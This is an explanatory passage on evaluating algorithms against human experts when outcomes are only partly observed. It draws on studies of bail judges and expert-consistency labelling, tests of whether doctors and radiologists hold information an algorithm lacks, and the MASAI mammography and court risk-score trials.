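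To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who differed in leniency. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and one releases 90 out of 100 while the other releases 80. The researchers would take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest, and compare the number of missed court dates among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict judge's 80. Because everyone in both groups was released, the comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done.

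In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number, starting with those the algorithm ranked riskiest, would have reduced them by 20.1%. The stricter judges could have taken all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but took only a third from that group. This suggests the judges were ranking defendants badly, not just setting a high threshold.

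The comparison depends on several assumptions, one of which is that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers compared cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and found no link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics.

Second, the lenient judges must not be unusually good at spotting risks that are missing from the records. The algorithm starts with people they have already screened, so it would otherwise get credit for their skill. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the people the lenient judges had released and used it to predict how many of the stricter judges' releases would miss court. If the lenient judges had screened better, these predictions would have been too low, but they were about right.

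Third, the judges must have wanted to prevent missed court dates, not something else, such as violent crime. A simulation that kept the release rate the same suggested that the algorithm would also reduce re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, although it had not been trained to do so. But judges may have other aims that the data don't record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also notes that a judge decides how much bail to set, so the choice isn't simply between jail and release.

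The leniency comparison shows only what would happen if judges jailed more people. To study an algorithm that would also release people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes for those people. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people. They then assumed that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court if released, and the reduction was still about 14%. The judges' private information is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gain, but even the lower figure depends on the assumption that the other jailed defendants would have behaved as predicted from their records.

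Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing defendants in the order this model predicted led to better results than the judges achieved. The model had less information than the judges, but it left out whatever made them treat similar defendants differently, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance. Some of what judges saw in court may have been useful, but the noise in their decisions seems to have outweighed it.

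### Learning from experts where they agree

The leniency method can't help with defendants whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of people who are ineligible for bail. De-Arteaga, one of the researchers behind that paper, and her colleagues propose using the experts' decisions in such cases, on the assumption that experts who consistently make the same choice are usually right. Their method has three steps:

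1. Train a model to predict what experts will decide, and select the cases where it is at least 95% sure.
2. Drop cases where the prediction depends mainly on one or a few experts. This matters because most records contain only one expert's decision per case, and some experts see unusual cases.
3. Train the final system on the experts' decisions in the remaining cases and on recorded outcomes everywhere else.

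Learning from decisions that experts make consistently also helps when the recorded outcome only partly reflects what they were judging. If child welfare call workers almost always investigate a certain kind of report, the system can learn that those children are at risk even if few of them are later removed from their homes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are at least as good as recorded outcomes if experts' decisions match the real need at least as often as the outcomes do in cases where the experts are consistent. But they acknowledge that the data can't show whether this condition holds. It may not hold if consistent experts share a bias.

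To see how much damage such a bias could do, the researchers simulated experts who chose which emergency patients should get priority. They used real patients' vital signs but defined who truly needed priority themselves, so they could measure how well each system ranked the patients.

| Simulated experts | Area under the ROC curve, trained on outcomes only | Area under the ROC curve, trained on outcomes and consistent decisions |
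|---|---|---|
| Very accurate for some patients, random for others | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of the experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method did not adopt the experts' bias against women when only some experts were biased or when they applied the bias to only some women, because their decisions about women then varied too much to count as consistent. When every expert denied priority to every woman, the system learned to do the same. The gain in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had made the simulated experts highly accurate about patients whose needs the recorded outcome did not capture.

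One warning sign they suggest is a large change in how often the system selects members of one group after it learns from the experts. In the last scenario, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased scenarios. But a large shift could also mean the experts have corrected a bias in the outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by their predicted costs. Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so learning from fair-minded experts should change whom the algorithm selects.

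### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something useful that isn't in the algorithm. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by looking at patients whom an algorithm can't tell apart. If doctors can still pick out those who will become seriously ill, they must be using information or reasoning that the algorithm lacks.

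Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 20 of them will have a serious complication. A doctor admits 50, including 16 of the 20, and sends the other 50 home. If we treat each admission as a prediction of a complication, the doctor is correct for 62 patients. An algorithm that predicts no complication for anyone is correct for 80. But the complication rate is 32% among the patients the doctor admitted and 8% among those sent home, whereas the algorithm can only give every patient the same 20% risk.

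The covariance between the doctor's decisions and the outcomes measures this extra information. It is the share of patients who were both admitted and had a complication, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated:

covariance = 0.16 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06

In real data, few patients have identical records. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome well. Within each group, every such algorithm's predictions must have a covariance with the outcome of no more than a small number α, in either direction. They prove that for any algorithm of that type:

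squared error using the expert's answer ≤ squared error of the algorithm − 4 × covariance² + 2α

In the example, the algorithm's average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Replacing its 20% with 32% or 8%, depending on the doctor's decision, lowers the error by 0.0144 to 0.1456. This reduction is exactly 4 × 0.06² because α is zero when the records are identical.

The emergency study applied the idea to 2,893 patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors can use a risk score with nine inputs to help decide whom to admit. At most values of the score, the doctors' admission decisions still predicted which patients would have an adverse event. This is good evidence that the doctors knew something the score didn't include. However, part of the link could arise if hospitals recorded more adverse events among admitted patients, a potential selective labels issue that Alur and colleagues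 acknowledge.

The X-ray example in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* is less convincing. Eight algorithms all flagged 148 of the 500 CheXpert X-rays as showing a partly or fully collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group who didn't have the condition, while the algorithms cleared none. But the reference standard was again the vote of five other radiologists, so the result may only reflect conventions that radiologists share. The algorithms' underlying scores might also have distinguished between some of the patients they all flagged.

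Another experiment in the paper used a real outcome. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, and a model was right 72.2% of the time. The participants' guesses still helped to predict success among groups that the model scored similarly. However, the model used only 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people in it, so the guesses might not have improved the predictions of a system that used the whole image.

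These results are compatible with those from New York, where a model of the judges did better than the judges, because the two tests measure different things. An expert can have useful extra information and still apply it so inconsistently that the average decision gets worse. An algorithm's better performance therefore doesn't justify ignoring the experts.

### The MASAI mammography trial

None of these methods shows what happens when experts use a system at work. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

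Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* more than three years after the last women joined the study, partly because interval cancers can take two years to appear. The detection rates and the reduction in workload come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

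| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if it increased the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that AI support was not much worse by this measure, but did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

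The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity counts only known cancers. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers found early, which would be a benefit. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment. These results can't separate the two groups, but longer follow-up would help.

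The women screened with AI support also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers reported them only as descriptive results.

### A trial of risk scores in court

Imai and colleagues ran an experiment in a court, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A judge deciding whether to release people after arrest received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases. A later paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), explains how to use such a trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with an algorithm, and an algorithm alone.

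Random assignment helps with selective labels. Suppose that there are 1,000 cases in each group, and that the results are as follows.

| | Judge alone | Judge with risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released and came to court | 560 | 600 |
| Released and missed court | 140 | 120 |
| Jailed | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have come to court. But defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the number who would come to court if released, N, should be about the same in both. The judge alone needlessly jailed N − 560 defendants, and the judge with scores needlessly jailed N − 600. The scores therefore prevented about 40 needless detentions, whatever N is, and 20 missed court dates.

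This works only if the scores affect defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision. A defendant who knew about a high score might behave differently, which is one reason to keep defendants unaware of which group they are in.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder. The algorithm makes a recommendation in every case, but if it would release someone whom the judge jailed, we can't observe what that person would have done after release. Without further assumptions, the tester can only calculate a range for how well the algorithm would have done.

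### Using a system is different from competing with it

Comparing a system with experts tests the system on its own, an approach Miller objected to. How much the system adds in practice also depends on when experts follow its advice and whether its mistakes differ from theirs.

A weaker system can be more useful than a stronger one if it catches cases the expert misses. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of cancers and a system finds 70%. If their misses are unrelated and the hospital investigates whatever either of them flags, it will find 94% of cancers, though with more false alarms. A system that finds the same 80% of cancers as the radiologist would add no detections, yet it would score higher than the more useful system if each were judged only by its own detection rate.

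Advice can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. A contest between judges and an algorithm would not detect this effect, because the judges would never see the algorithm's advice.

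People can also change how they use a system over time. In the study of lung clots, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues couldn't tell whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had become more willing to defer to it. Patient mortality was roughly unchanged after the hospitals introduced the system, but this was not a randomised comparison.

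Even trials of the same kind of software can measure different things. MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and to help them find cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other studies. ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and a Korean study gave AI to radiologists who were already reading alone. The review calculates an average effect across the three studies but advises readers not to use it. A hospital choosing between these arrangements needs evidence about the one it plans to adopt.

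It also needs evidence about the right version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. The study that examined AI scores for interval cancers compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 of what appears to be the same program. The newer version gave the highest score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5% compared with 87.1%), but to about the same share of interval cancers. Testers can rerun a comparison like this on stored mammograms whenever the software changes, but a new trial takes years. In November 2026, England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).
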